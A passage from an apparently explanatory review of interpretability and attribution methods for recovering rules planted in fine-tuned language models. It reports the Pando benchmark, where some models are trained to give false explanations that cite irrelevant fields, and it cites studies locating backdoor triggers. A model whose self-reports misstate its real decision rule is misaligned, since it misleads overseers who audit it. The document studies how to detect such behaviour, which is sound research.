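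A label can also describe a feature correctly but omit a condition. One feature with the label "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. An investigator who trusted the label would expect the feature to work in any language. The model might still recognise the French phrase through other features, so this result doesn't show that the model's rule also misses the phrase in French.

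### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the network but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* also has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input, so its features represent steps in a computation. Circuit tracing links these features across layers by estimating how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the final logits. In the lizard task, the resulting graph might run from a feature at the word "lizard" to one at the last token, then to the logit for "True".

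Peng, Movva and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and others (2025), in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. Interventions on the model supported this interpretation. Researchers need such interventions because an attribution graph provides only hypotheses about which features depend on which. The features in the graph also need verbal labels, so the labelling problems remain.

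### Tests against known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features detect known concepts better than ordinary probes. They collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising basketball players' names or grammatical sentences, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the full activations.

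They compared a researcher who had only the standard methods with one who also had SAE probes. For each dataset, both researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and reported its test result. With plenty of data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average result was slightly worse than the first researcher's. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they did worse when the test texts were a different kind from the training texts.

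An earlier report found a small advantage for SAE probes that used all tokens instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found a similar advantage. When their SAE probes used all tokens, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. The figure fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines could also use all tokens.

These results are unsurprising in one respect, because the code is computed from the activation and so can't contain more information than the activation does. The experiment also doesn't test the labels, since a probe can use a feature regardless of its label. *AxBench* is more relevant to an investigator who has to write a rule in words.

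*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various methods distinguish texts that express a concept from texts that don't. It used 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed it and near misses that used a related word in a different sense. Most methods could learn from 144 training examples. The table gives the average AUROC over two Gemma models and two layers of each.

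| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of the two classes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 |

The last row shows how well a label describes its own feature. If "references to lizards" were an accurate label, the feature would be active on texts about lizards and inactive on others. An AUROC of 0.695 is better than the 0.5 of guessing, but an investigator who writes her rule from such labels will often be misled. The fourth row's features come from the same dictionaries, but Wu and colleagues chose them by their activity. That row shows that the dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, though often not the one with the matching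 label. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

Both of these studies use concepts that a researcher chose, not the ones on which a classifier bases its decisions. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying the classifier's own concepts with a method called ClassifSAE. The method trains an SAE on the activations of a fine-tuned text classifier, at the token just before the label, while training a small additional classifier to reproduce the model's own labels from a subset of the SAE's features. This encourages the SAE to gather the features relevant to the decision in that subset. In a news classifier, the features included one for technology companies and one for cybersecurity and spam.

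In a comparison with an ordinary TopK SAE and three other concept-extraction methods, across seven models and four datasets, ClassifSAE produced the features that were most coherent in meaning. Removing ClassifSAE's features changed the models' predictions more than removing those of any other method except HI-Concept, which took up to six times as long to train.

No one knows the true concepts behind these classifiers, so the comparison can't show whether the extracted ones are correct. The comparison's measure of coherence would also work poorly for many planted rules. The measure encodes the meaning of each sentence that activates a feature as a vector, then averages the similarity between these vectors. A perfect feature for "ends with a digit" would score badly, since strings that end with a digit can be about anything. ClassifSAE also discourages features that are active on too large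 a share of the inputs. If half of all strings contain "lizard", this could count against the feature that the investigator needs.

### Random dictionaries and artificial data

A feature may predict a concept simply because the dictionary is so large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. Using five features together to detect a concept, these partly random SAEs came within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones. Another variant, whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, preserved the model's predictions about as well as a standard SAE, and sometimes better. High detection accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training has found the directions the model uses.

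On artificial data, researchers can compare an SAE's directions with the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in an experiment with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. A method designed to improve recovery found all of them when its assumptions about how often features occur were right, and 3.9 percent when those assumptions were wrong. With a real language model, the investigator doesn't know how many features the SAE should use at a time or how often each one occurs. If her SAE has no feature for "lizard", its settings may be the reason, so she can't conclude that the model doesn't represent the word.

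### Is an unknown rule a better use for SAEs?

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that these concern detecting known concepts, where SAEs have no special advantage because a researcher can train a probe or ask a language model. They argue that SAEs are useful for discovering which concept matters when the researcher can't name it beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. By this definition, recovering a planted rule counts as discovery, since the investigator knows what a lizard is but not that the model's labels depend on it.

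Their main evidence comes from a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and turned the features' labels into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or looking for telling words and phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Faulty features also do less damage in generating hypotheses than in detection, because once the investigator has written "contains 'lizard'", she can test the rule on new strings without the SAE. Gaps in the feature's coverage then no longer affect the result.

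In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They see a stronger case for SAEs where a reusable list of detailed features helps with discovery. They consider the disagreement between positive and negative results on classification unresolved because the studies differ in models, data, baselines and feature selection methods.

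The argument applies to some planted rules more than others. For "contains 'lizard'", the investigator could count how often each word occurs in True and False strings, and "lizard" would rank first without any access to the model's internals. An SAE is more useful for "contains a French word", since no single word stands for that property.

Even then, success wouldn't show that looking inside the model had helped. In the headline study, the SAE described the texts and gave no information about how readers chose their labels. An investigator who ranks features by their association with a model's labels is also using the SAE only to describe the texts. She might do equally well with an SAE trained on a different model, so her success might not depend on access to this model's internals. Ranking features by their effect on the labels avoids this problem because that effect depends on how this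 particular model turns its activations into labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a real discovery of this kind in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature, active mainly on full stops, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe led to the same conclusion, but only after the researchers had run it on 2.8 million tokens of other text to see what it responded to. The SAE was more convenient here because its features often come with labels and can separate influences that a probe combines.

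SAE features also don't reveal how a rule combines its concepts. Suppose a model answers True if a string contains exactly one of the words "lizard" and "broke", and each word occurs independently in half of the strings. Each word then occurs in half of the True strings and half of the False ones, so both features get an association score of zero, and an investigator who ranks features by association will miss them. Ranking by effect can find them, but only if she averages the size of each change in the model's answer, regardless of direction. Removing "lizard" changes True to False when "broke" is absent and False to True when "broke" is present, so the signed changes could cancel out.

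## What attribution scores recover

Ranking dictionary features by their effect on the label is a form of attribution. The same calculation works on the words or fields of the input, and the investigator then needs no dictionary or feature labels that might be wrong.

### Computing the scores

Input erasure is the most direct way to score a token. It runs the model with and without the token and records the change in z(T) − z(F), the lead of "True" over "False". A string of 40 tokens takes 41 runs.

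Gradients estimate the effect of every token at once. Let x_i be the vector for token i, and let g = z(T) − z(F). One forward run through the model gives g, and one backward run gives the gradient ∂g/∂x_i for every token. Gradient saliency is the length of this gradient:

saliency of token i = ‖∂g/∂x_i‖

It measures how sensitive g is to the token but not whether the token favours True or False. Gradient times input costs the same and has a sign:

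gradient times input for token i = x_i · ∂g/∂x_i

If g were a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, this would be exactly the amount the token adds to g. But language models contain operations for which the formula gives wrong scores. They repeatedly rescale vectors to a standard size. Making a vector 10 percent longer before this step has almost no effect, so the scores of its numbers add up to about zero, however much the model relies on it. Many models also multiply activations together. If the activations are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the formula gives each of them a score of 6.

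Relevance patching (RelP) corrects both errors. It treats the rescaling factor as a constant and halves the gradients at multiplications. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method. The rules change only the backward run, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. That run produces a coefficient ρ, which replaces the gradient.

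Jafari and colleagues designed RelP to estimate the results of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from one run into another and measures the change in the output. If n is the activation,

RelP score = (n for the patch input − n for the original input) · ρ

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, while RelP needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all of them. Attribution patching needs the same three runs as RelP but uses the ordinary gradient instead of the corrected gradient ρ. Without a patch input, an investigator can use x_i · ρ, which is gradient times input with ρ as the gradient.

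Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model had to name the person receiving an object. They tested three kinds of component in eight models, and RelP correlated more strongly with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.77 for RelP and 0.39 for the other estimate. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, so it remains a rough estimate there.

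Each of these methods scores one input at a time, so the investigator has to find a rule that fits the scores and labels of many inputs. If a field covers several tokens, she also has to combine their scores, which Zhong and colleagues do by adding up the gradient norms. In their *Pando* benchmark, gradient saliency and RelP were the only white-box tools that consistently improved predictions.

### Two rules that one input can hide

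Suppose the planted rule is "A and B", where A and B are fields equal to 1 for true and 0 for false, and the model computes g = A × B − ½. If both fields are 0, changing either one alone has no effect on g. The gradient for A is B and the gradient for B is A, so both gradients are also zero.

| A | B | Label | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | False | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | False | 0 | 1 |
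| 0 | 1 | False | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | True | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the four inputs fixes this. A and B each get an average of ½, while a field that the model ignores gets zero. But the averages don't show how the fields combine. For "A or B", the model could compute g = A + B − A × B − ½, and the averages would again be ½. To tell the two rules apart, the investigator has to look at each input separately. Under "and", A has a nonzero gradient only when B is true, and under "or", only when B is false.

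The scores also depend on how the model computes the rule. A model that uses g = A + B − 1.5 gives the same labels as "A and B", but the gradients of g with respect to A and B are both 1 on every input.

A threshold can hide a field in a different way. Take the rule "risk above 70" and an input with a risk of 90. Suppose the model computes

g = 10 × s − 5 + 0.01 × t, where s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(risk − 70)/2)

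Here t is the number of turns in a conversation. It hardly matters, since 50 turns move the cut-off by less than half a point of risk. But at a risk of 90, s is already 0.99995 and can barely rise further. One more point of risk adds about 0.0002 to g, while one more turn adds 0.01. Gradient saliency therefore scores the irrelevant field over 40 times as high as the one that decides the label. (A language model reads "90" as one or more tokens, so the real gradients are for their vectors, but saturation has the same effect.)

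Varied inputs help here too. The gradient for risk is 1.25 at a risk of 70 and averages about 0.1 over all risks from 0 to 100. That average is ten times the gradient for turns. But some inputs need to be near the threshold, because risk has the larger gradient only between about 58 and 82. Ten random inputs have a 6 percent chance of all falling outside that range.

Integrated gradients apply the same idea to a single input. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b to the real input, then multiplies by the difference between them:

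integrated gradient for token i = (x_i − b_i) · average of ∂g/∂x_i along the line

The line from a baseline risk of 0 to 90 crosses the threshold, so risk gets a score of almost 10. The line from 100 to 90 doesn't cross it, and the score is close to zero. The score therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and each step along the line requires another forward and backward run. RelP needs less computation but may not solve the problem. A network could build the threshold from one unit that starts rising at a risk of 69 and another that starts at 71 and counts negatively. At 90 their effects cancel, and so do their RelP coefficients.

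### Searching for a planted shortcut

Researchers have often judged attribution by whether it highlights the words people consider important, but a model may rely on other words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, therefore recommends tests with a planted shortcut, where the researcher knows what the model uses. Another common test removes or masks parts of the input based on their attribution scores. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method can do better on this test just because the altered input keeps more information.

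In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted three types of shortcut in text classifiers. In the first, a single made-up token determined the label. In the second, it did so only when another token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. They added examples with the shortcut to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, enlarging each by 20 percent. The trained models labelled at least 99.7 percent of new texts correctly when only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained without the shortcut scored 50 percent, so the planted tokens must have determined the trained models' labels.

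The table shows the share of the highest-scoring tokens that belonged to the shortcut, averaged over the three datasets. Bastings and colleagues looked at the top token for single-token shortcuts and the top two for the others. BERT is a transformer from 2018, and an LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence. LIME hides random subsets of the tokens, here 3,000 times per text, and fits a weighted sum to the model's answers. The integrated gradients figures use the baseline that worked best with each network.

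| Method | BERT: single / context / order | LSTM: single / context / order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 99% / 95% / 99% | 77% / 51% / 53% |
| Gradient times input | 43% / 45% / 43% | 100% / 60% / 87% |
| Integrated gradients | 80% / 57% / 60% | 100% / 78% / 86% |
| LIME | 99% / 75% / 75% | 100% / 78% / 77% |

Gradient saliency was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on every type of shortcut. A method's success on the simplest shortcut was also a poor guide to its success on the others. Gradient times input always found the single token in the LSTM, but for one dataset it found only 35 percent of the tokens when the shortcut depended on context.

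When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in BERT's gradients instead of taking the length, positive and negative numbers could cancel, and precision fell to between 34 and 46 percent. Using probabilities instead of logits made little difference to gradient saliency, as expected, because for any one input the conversion multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

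Even with perfect precision, the investigator would still have to infer the rule from the highlighted tokens. For the ordered pair, a good method highlights the same two tokens whichever comes first, so she has to compare their order with the labels. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of specific tokens partly because a person would struggle to spot even a simple grammatical or positional rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

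In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted a feature that a model couldn't succeed without. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their classifier labelled over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, so it had to be using the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received only 8.6 percent of the total weight, so these weights would hardly have helped anyone find the rule.

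They also trained 100 image classifiers on randomly labeled images in which a watermark, blur or other change marked one class. They tested five attribution methods, and SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect across combinations of other features, did best. In the classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy, SHAP placed 69 percent of its attribution on the altered area, which covered 40 percent of the image on average. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

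Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*) found the same asymmetry in a language model's SAE features. Using pairs of texts with a known difference, they located an inserted sentiment signal with an AUROC of 0.79, but a deleted one with only 0.52, barely better than guessing. Under a rule such as "contains 'lizard'", a string is False because the word is missing, and no token in the string can receive credit for that. An investigator will therefore learn more from the scores on True strings.

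### Signals that the investigator doesn't expect

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution also helps people who don't know which signal to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with normal classifiers that ignored these signals.

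For each of four gradient-based methods, the researchers scored how closely its map of important pixels resembled a map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. When the task was estimating age from hand X-rays, the score was 0.65 to 0.81 for classifiers that used the tag, but it was also 0.46 to 0.61 for normal classifiers shown an image with the tag. The maps could therefore suggest that a classifier relied on the tag when it didn't. The methods were also unreliable for blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

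On images without the tag, a map can't highlight it. For three of the four methods, the maps of flawed and normal classifiers still differed on these images, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, but an investigator usually has no second classifier for comparison. Even if she saw a difference, she couldn't tell from it that a tag was the cause.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw attribution maps gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible false signals, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The maps may have made people more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still be effective for unknown signals, and proposes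 a way to compare them.

The lizard task is easier in one respect because about half of the strings contain the decisive word. But if the model also answers True to the made-up word "zyrpluk", attribution scores cannot reveal this unless one of the investigator's strings contains that word.

### Language models with known decisive inputs

Later tests on language models partly confirm these results. In *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a score combining attention and gradients made planted rare tokens such as "tq" stand out in a BERT classifier. Such tokens are the simplest kind of shortcut, and Bastings and colleagues had also found them easy to detect in BERT.

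A rule given through examples in the prompt is harder to trace. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which all examples but one fitted two rules. For instance, "like" with a city was True and "love" with an animal was False, which fits both "contains 'like'" and "contains a city". A single example of "like" with an animal showed which rule was right. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion weights on these tasks. For correct answers only, they added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example scored highest.

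Input erasure generally worked best, which Ye and colleagues expected because the task cannot be solved without the decisive example. Gradient saliency often beat integrated gradients. Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, whereas asking the model to name the most informative example worked better on them. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some often failed when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt.

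A planted shortcut may also account for only part of a model's behaviour. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name always came with a positive label and another's with a negative one. These names appeared in about 0.3 percent of the training reviews. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent, so the name changed many predictions, but the rest of the review still affected them. A high attribution score for the name would be correct, but "negative if it mentions this actor" would poorly describe the rule the model applied.

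Eshuijs and colleagues found that the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points compared with a random name. They traced much of this drop to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When they kept the random name but copied in the "negative" name's activations along the path through these heads, accuracy still fell by 11 points. The intervention confirmed that this path contributes to the label, which a high attribution score alone can't establish.

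*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why that check is necessary, using a model with a planted trigger linked to French output. In late layers, an SAE feature can get a high gradient score because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the response to the trigger.

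## A direct comparison on 720 models with planted decision trees

The tests of probes, SAE features and attribution described so far used different models and rules, so their scores don't show which source an investigator should prefer. Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to compare the sources directly. For each model, every investigator receives the same ten labelled inputs. Investigators differ only in whether they also receive the model's own explanation, the output of one white-box tool, or nothing else.

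### The models and their rules

Every model in *Pando* answers yes or no to a description with ten named fields. In the three scenarios, the question is whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a safety policy. Five fields have two possible values, such as new or used for a car's condition, and the other five are whole numbers, such as the car's price.

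To plant a decision tree of depth d, Zhong and colleagues drew d of the ten fields at random and built the tree so that every path tests each of them once. The order of the tests and their cut-offs can differ between branches. The number of paths doubles with each level, from two at depth 1 to 16 at depth 4. The researchers assigned yes or no to the end of each path at random, but kept the share of yes answers between 40 and 60 percent.

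The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on each rule, using LoRA and 100,000 examples. The training descriptions used about 1,000 different wordings, and the test descriptions used another that did not appear in training. The researchers kept a model only if it labelled more than 95 percent of 2,000 new descriptions correctly, and otherwise trained a replacement. The rule each model applies should therefore be close to the planted one on inputs of this kind.

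The 720 models fall into three groups according to what they learned to write after the yes or no. The first group learned to write nothing more. The second learned to add a true explanation, which lists the tests on the input's path through the tree. The third learned to add a false explanation, taken from a second tree that uses none of the same fields. There are 20 models for each combination of group, scenario and depth.

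Zhong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a depth-3 rule for the safety scenario. An unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 out of 100 makes a request with a complexity of 85 and an estimated risk of 90. Oversight is low and logging is off. The tree first tests oversight, then logging, then whether the estimated risk is above 70, and the answer is yes. A model from the second group would add that oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A model from the third group would add that the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. These statements are also true of the input, and they sound like good reasons to flag a request, but the planted rule ignores all three fields. (The tree is only an illustration, since its answers aren't balanced enough for the benchmark.)

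### What the investigator receives

For each model, the researchers prepared 100 test descriptions, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. They picked ten at random and gave them to GPT-5.1, together with the model's labels and any additional evidence. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 descriptions. The score is the rule's accuracy on these 90. Always guessing the more common label among the ten would score about 48 percent. This is slightly below half because the full set of 100 is balanced, so a label that is overrepresented among the ten is underrepresented among the 90.

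Zhong and colleagues gave every method the same ten inputs to avoid an imbalance they saw in AuditBench, another collection of test models, where black-box investigators had a much larger budget than those using SAEs.

To get an explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with the model's own label and the word "because", then let it continue for ten tokens. Each explanation gave a reason for one decision, and GPT-5.1 had to combine ten of these reasons into a rule.

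One model had the rule "yes if the car is used". For a used BMW, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, but price was close behind at 6.82, and colour came last at 0.91. The model had learned to write only yes or no, and its reply stopped after "because". The logit lens showed "yes" as the top token from the middle layers on, but the label already gave GPT-5.1 that answer. The SAE features that gradients ranked highest had descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts", which don't help identify a rule about cars.

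### Accuracy in the three groups

The table shows average held-out accuracy in percent for each group of 240 models. The last row shows the program described earlier, which takes a vote among decision trees. All other investigators used GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1.

| Evidence besides the ten labels | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
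| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None (tree-voting program) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The 90 percent confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way. They probably overstate the uncertainty about differences within a column, because every method worked on the same models and a difficult rule lowers every method's score. Differences between columns are less informative, since each column has its own models and rules.

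True explanations were the best source in their column, raising accuracy by 8.8 points over labels alone, compared with 6.4 for RelP. Even correct explanations can leave errors. If all 16 paths of a depth-4 tree are equally likely, ten inputs cover only seven or eight of them on average, so GPT-5.1 gets no explanation for the others. Ten tokens are also too few to list four tests.

For models not trained on explanations, asking for one raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, within the margin of error. The improvement came from the simplest rules, with 2.6 points at depth 1, 3.2 at depth 2 and almost nothing at greater depths. In a recap of the project, Zhong and colleagues note that these models sometimes gave relevant information despite being trained only on labels. GPT-4o similarly reported its preferences after learning from choices alone, but the effect here is much weaker.

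RelP added 4.7 points for these models and gradient saliency added 2.9. The other white-box tools added nothing. Zhong and colleagues describe them all as within about one point of labels alone, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points below labels alone in the first column and 2.3 below in the second. The researchers had to cut its output to about 200,000 tokens, and this much extra text may have made it harder for GPT-5.1 to use the labels.

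The size of RelP's advantage depends on how the models learned their rules. The researchers trained more car models on two other text formats. Across all three formats, RelP beat labels alone by 2.2 to 6.3 points for models without explanations, and by 1.1 to 6.0 points for models with false explanations.

### When the explanation contradicts the internals

The models with false explanations are a direct test of whether to trust a model's statement or its internals when the two disagree, because the fields in their explanations differ from the fields that determine their labels. RelP led to 78.7 percent accuracy, compared with 73.1 percent for the explanations. The difference was larger in field F1, which measures whether the recovered rule uses the right fields. Field F1 was 75.6 percent with RelP, 64.2 percent with labels alone and 56.2 percent with the explanations.

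An investigator who adopted the false rule would be right about half the time, because the fields in that rule are unrelated to the labels. GPT-5.1 was right 73.1 percent of the time, so it relied mostly on the ten examples. The false explanations still misled it somewhat. Its rules named a field from the false explanation 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent if its mistakes had been spread evenly over all the irrelevant fields. With RelP, the figures were 5.7 and 5.1 percent. The drop in accuracy compared with labels alone could be chance, but false explanations also lowered accuracy in the two other text formats, by 4.8 and 2.1 points.

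GPT-5.1 could detect that the explanations were unreliable by comparing them with the labels. In training, the label came from one tree and the reason from another, so the same reason could follow a yes on one input and a no on the next. If the false rule tests only tool access, for example, the model gives "tool access is enabled" as its reason for about as many yes answers as no answers. An investigator who compares the ten explanations can see that they don't account for the labels. A false rule that agreed with the labels on ordinary inputs, as "starts with 'lizard'" often does with "contains 'lizard'", would be much harder to detect. *Pando* has no models that give such explanations.

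What the models had learned to say hardly affected RelP, whose accuracy varied by only one point between the three groups. Training a model to cite irrelevant fields evidently didn't hide the relevant ones from attribution.

### Attribution compared with knowing the form of the rule

RelP looks less impressive next to the tree-voting program, which uses only the ten labels and the knowledge that the rule is a tree. RelP was ahead by 2.6 points on models without explanations and by 3.1 on those with true ones, but by only 0.2 on those with false ones. Gradient saliency was 0.8 points ahead in the first case and slightly behind in the other two. (The project's code repository by Zhong and colleagues lists gradients beside this program, but the procedure described in the paper doesn't use them.)

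An investigator who knows what kind of rule to look for can therefore get much of attribution's advantage in predicting labels without access to the model's internals. GPT-5.1 didn't know this, because its instructions asked for a concise rule with specific thresholds and didn't mention trees. The program also took its candidate cut-offs from the values in the test descriptions, although it didn't see their labels. With a natural task, an investigator usually doesn't know the form of the rule but can still use attribution.

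RelP does better on field F1, scoring 78.4 percent against the program's 68.0 on models without explanations, and 75.6 against 70.7 on models with false explanations. Field F1 isn't measured in quite the same way for both, since a field counts as the program's choice if it appears more often than average in the surviving trees, whereas GPT-5.1 has to name it in a rule. But RelP's higher scores suggest that attribution carries information about the deciding fields that the program doesn't extract from ten labels. A stronger test, which the paper doesn't include, would use the RelP scores in the tree-voting program to favour trees with high-scoring fields.

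### Deeper trees

The next table covers the models without explanations. Each cell gives held-out accuracy followed by field F1, both in percent.

| Evidence besides the ten labels | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 / 92.5 | 83.9 / 75.5 | 64.5 / 44.5 | 57.2 / 34.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 97.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 79.3 | 64.2 / 44.8 | 57.3 / 40.9 |
| RelP | 96.6 / 98.6 | 90.4 / 90.2 | 70.9 / 67.9 | 60.8 / 56.7 |
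| Gradient saliency | 96.6 / 97.5 | 87.7 / 83.7 | 68.5 / 64.9 | 58.6 / 48.3 |
| SAE features | 94.1 / 91.7 | 81.3 / 72.3 | 65.9 / 50.6 | 58.0 / 38.0 |
| None (tree-voting program) | 97.3 / 93.0 | 86.6 / 76.2 | 66.2 / 57.8 | 58.2 / 45.0 |

At depth 1, ten labels are nearly enough to recover the rule, so no source can add much. RelP's lead in accuracy over labels alone peaks at about 6.5 points at depths 2 and 3, then falls to 3.6 at depth 4. Its lead in field F1 grows until depth 3 and stays at about 23 points at depth 4. Attribution still identifies relevant fields in the deepest trees, but an investigator also needs to know the cut-offs and how the fields combine, which ten examples rarely determine.

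No method did well at depth 4. Copying the label of the most similar of the ten examples, without any rule, gave 59.0 percent accuracy, more than every method except RelP. With RelP, 81 percent of the fields that GPT-5.1 named were correct, but it found only 46 percent of the fields that mattered. With labels alone, the two figures were 50 and 28 percent.

Attribution helps most when there are few labelled inputs. With three inputs instead of ten, RelP's lead was about 10 points, both for models without explanations and for models with false ones. The lead shrank as the number of inputs rose to 50, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

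### Fields that decide and fields that are merely present

Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores directly, without GPT-5.1, to find out why only attribution helped. They wanted to know how far a field's score depends on which field it is, what value it has, and whether the planted rule uses it. Their analysis has four steps:

1. They took the 80 car models without explanations and the five fields with two values: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. For every labelled input, each tool gave each field a score. For RelP and gradient saliency, this was the sum over the field's tokens. For the logit lens, it was the average logit of the field's name, and for SAEs the total activity of all features whose labels mention the field.
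2. They predicted each score from the identity of the field alone, which amounts to using that field's average. The quality of the prediction is

   R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the overall average)

   and gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for.
3. They added the field's value, such as BMW or Toyota, and recorded how much R² rose.
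4. They added whether the planted rule uses the field, and again recorded the rise.

A tool that always gave brand a score of 10 and colour a score of 2 would reach its full R² in step 2 but would be useless for finding the rule. A tool that gave 10 to every field in the rule and 2 to every other field would have an R² near zero until step 4, because the researchers drew the fields in each rule at random.

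| Source of the scores | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient saliency | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, active features that are rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

More than half of the variation in RelP's scores comes from whether the rule uses the field. The logit lens's scores depend mostly on which field is being scored, whatever rule the model learned. Its scores for colour were misleading, because they tended to be lower in models that used colour than in models that didn't.

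A second analysis, on all ten fields, helps explain why RelP beats ordinary gradients. In models that did not use the price, gradient saliency gave it an average score of 45.6, higher than the scores for brand (41.9), condition (34.5) or colour (25.8) in models that used those fields. An investigator could easily conclude that such a model used the price. RelP's averages did not overlap in this way, since the lowest for a field in the rule was 7.7 and the highest for a field outside it was 7.3. The AUROC for telling whether a model uses a given field averaged 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for gradient saliency. For the logit lens and all the SAE scores it was about 0.50, no better than guessing.

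The used-car model shows the problem with SAE features. When the researchers kept only features with car-related labels, GPT-5.1 received the right clue, "phrases indicating the condition and quality of items", but also features for the BMW brand, vehicle safety and particular car models. All of these can be active because the description mentions a BMW in a certain condition, and they would be just as active in a model that decides by price.

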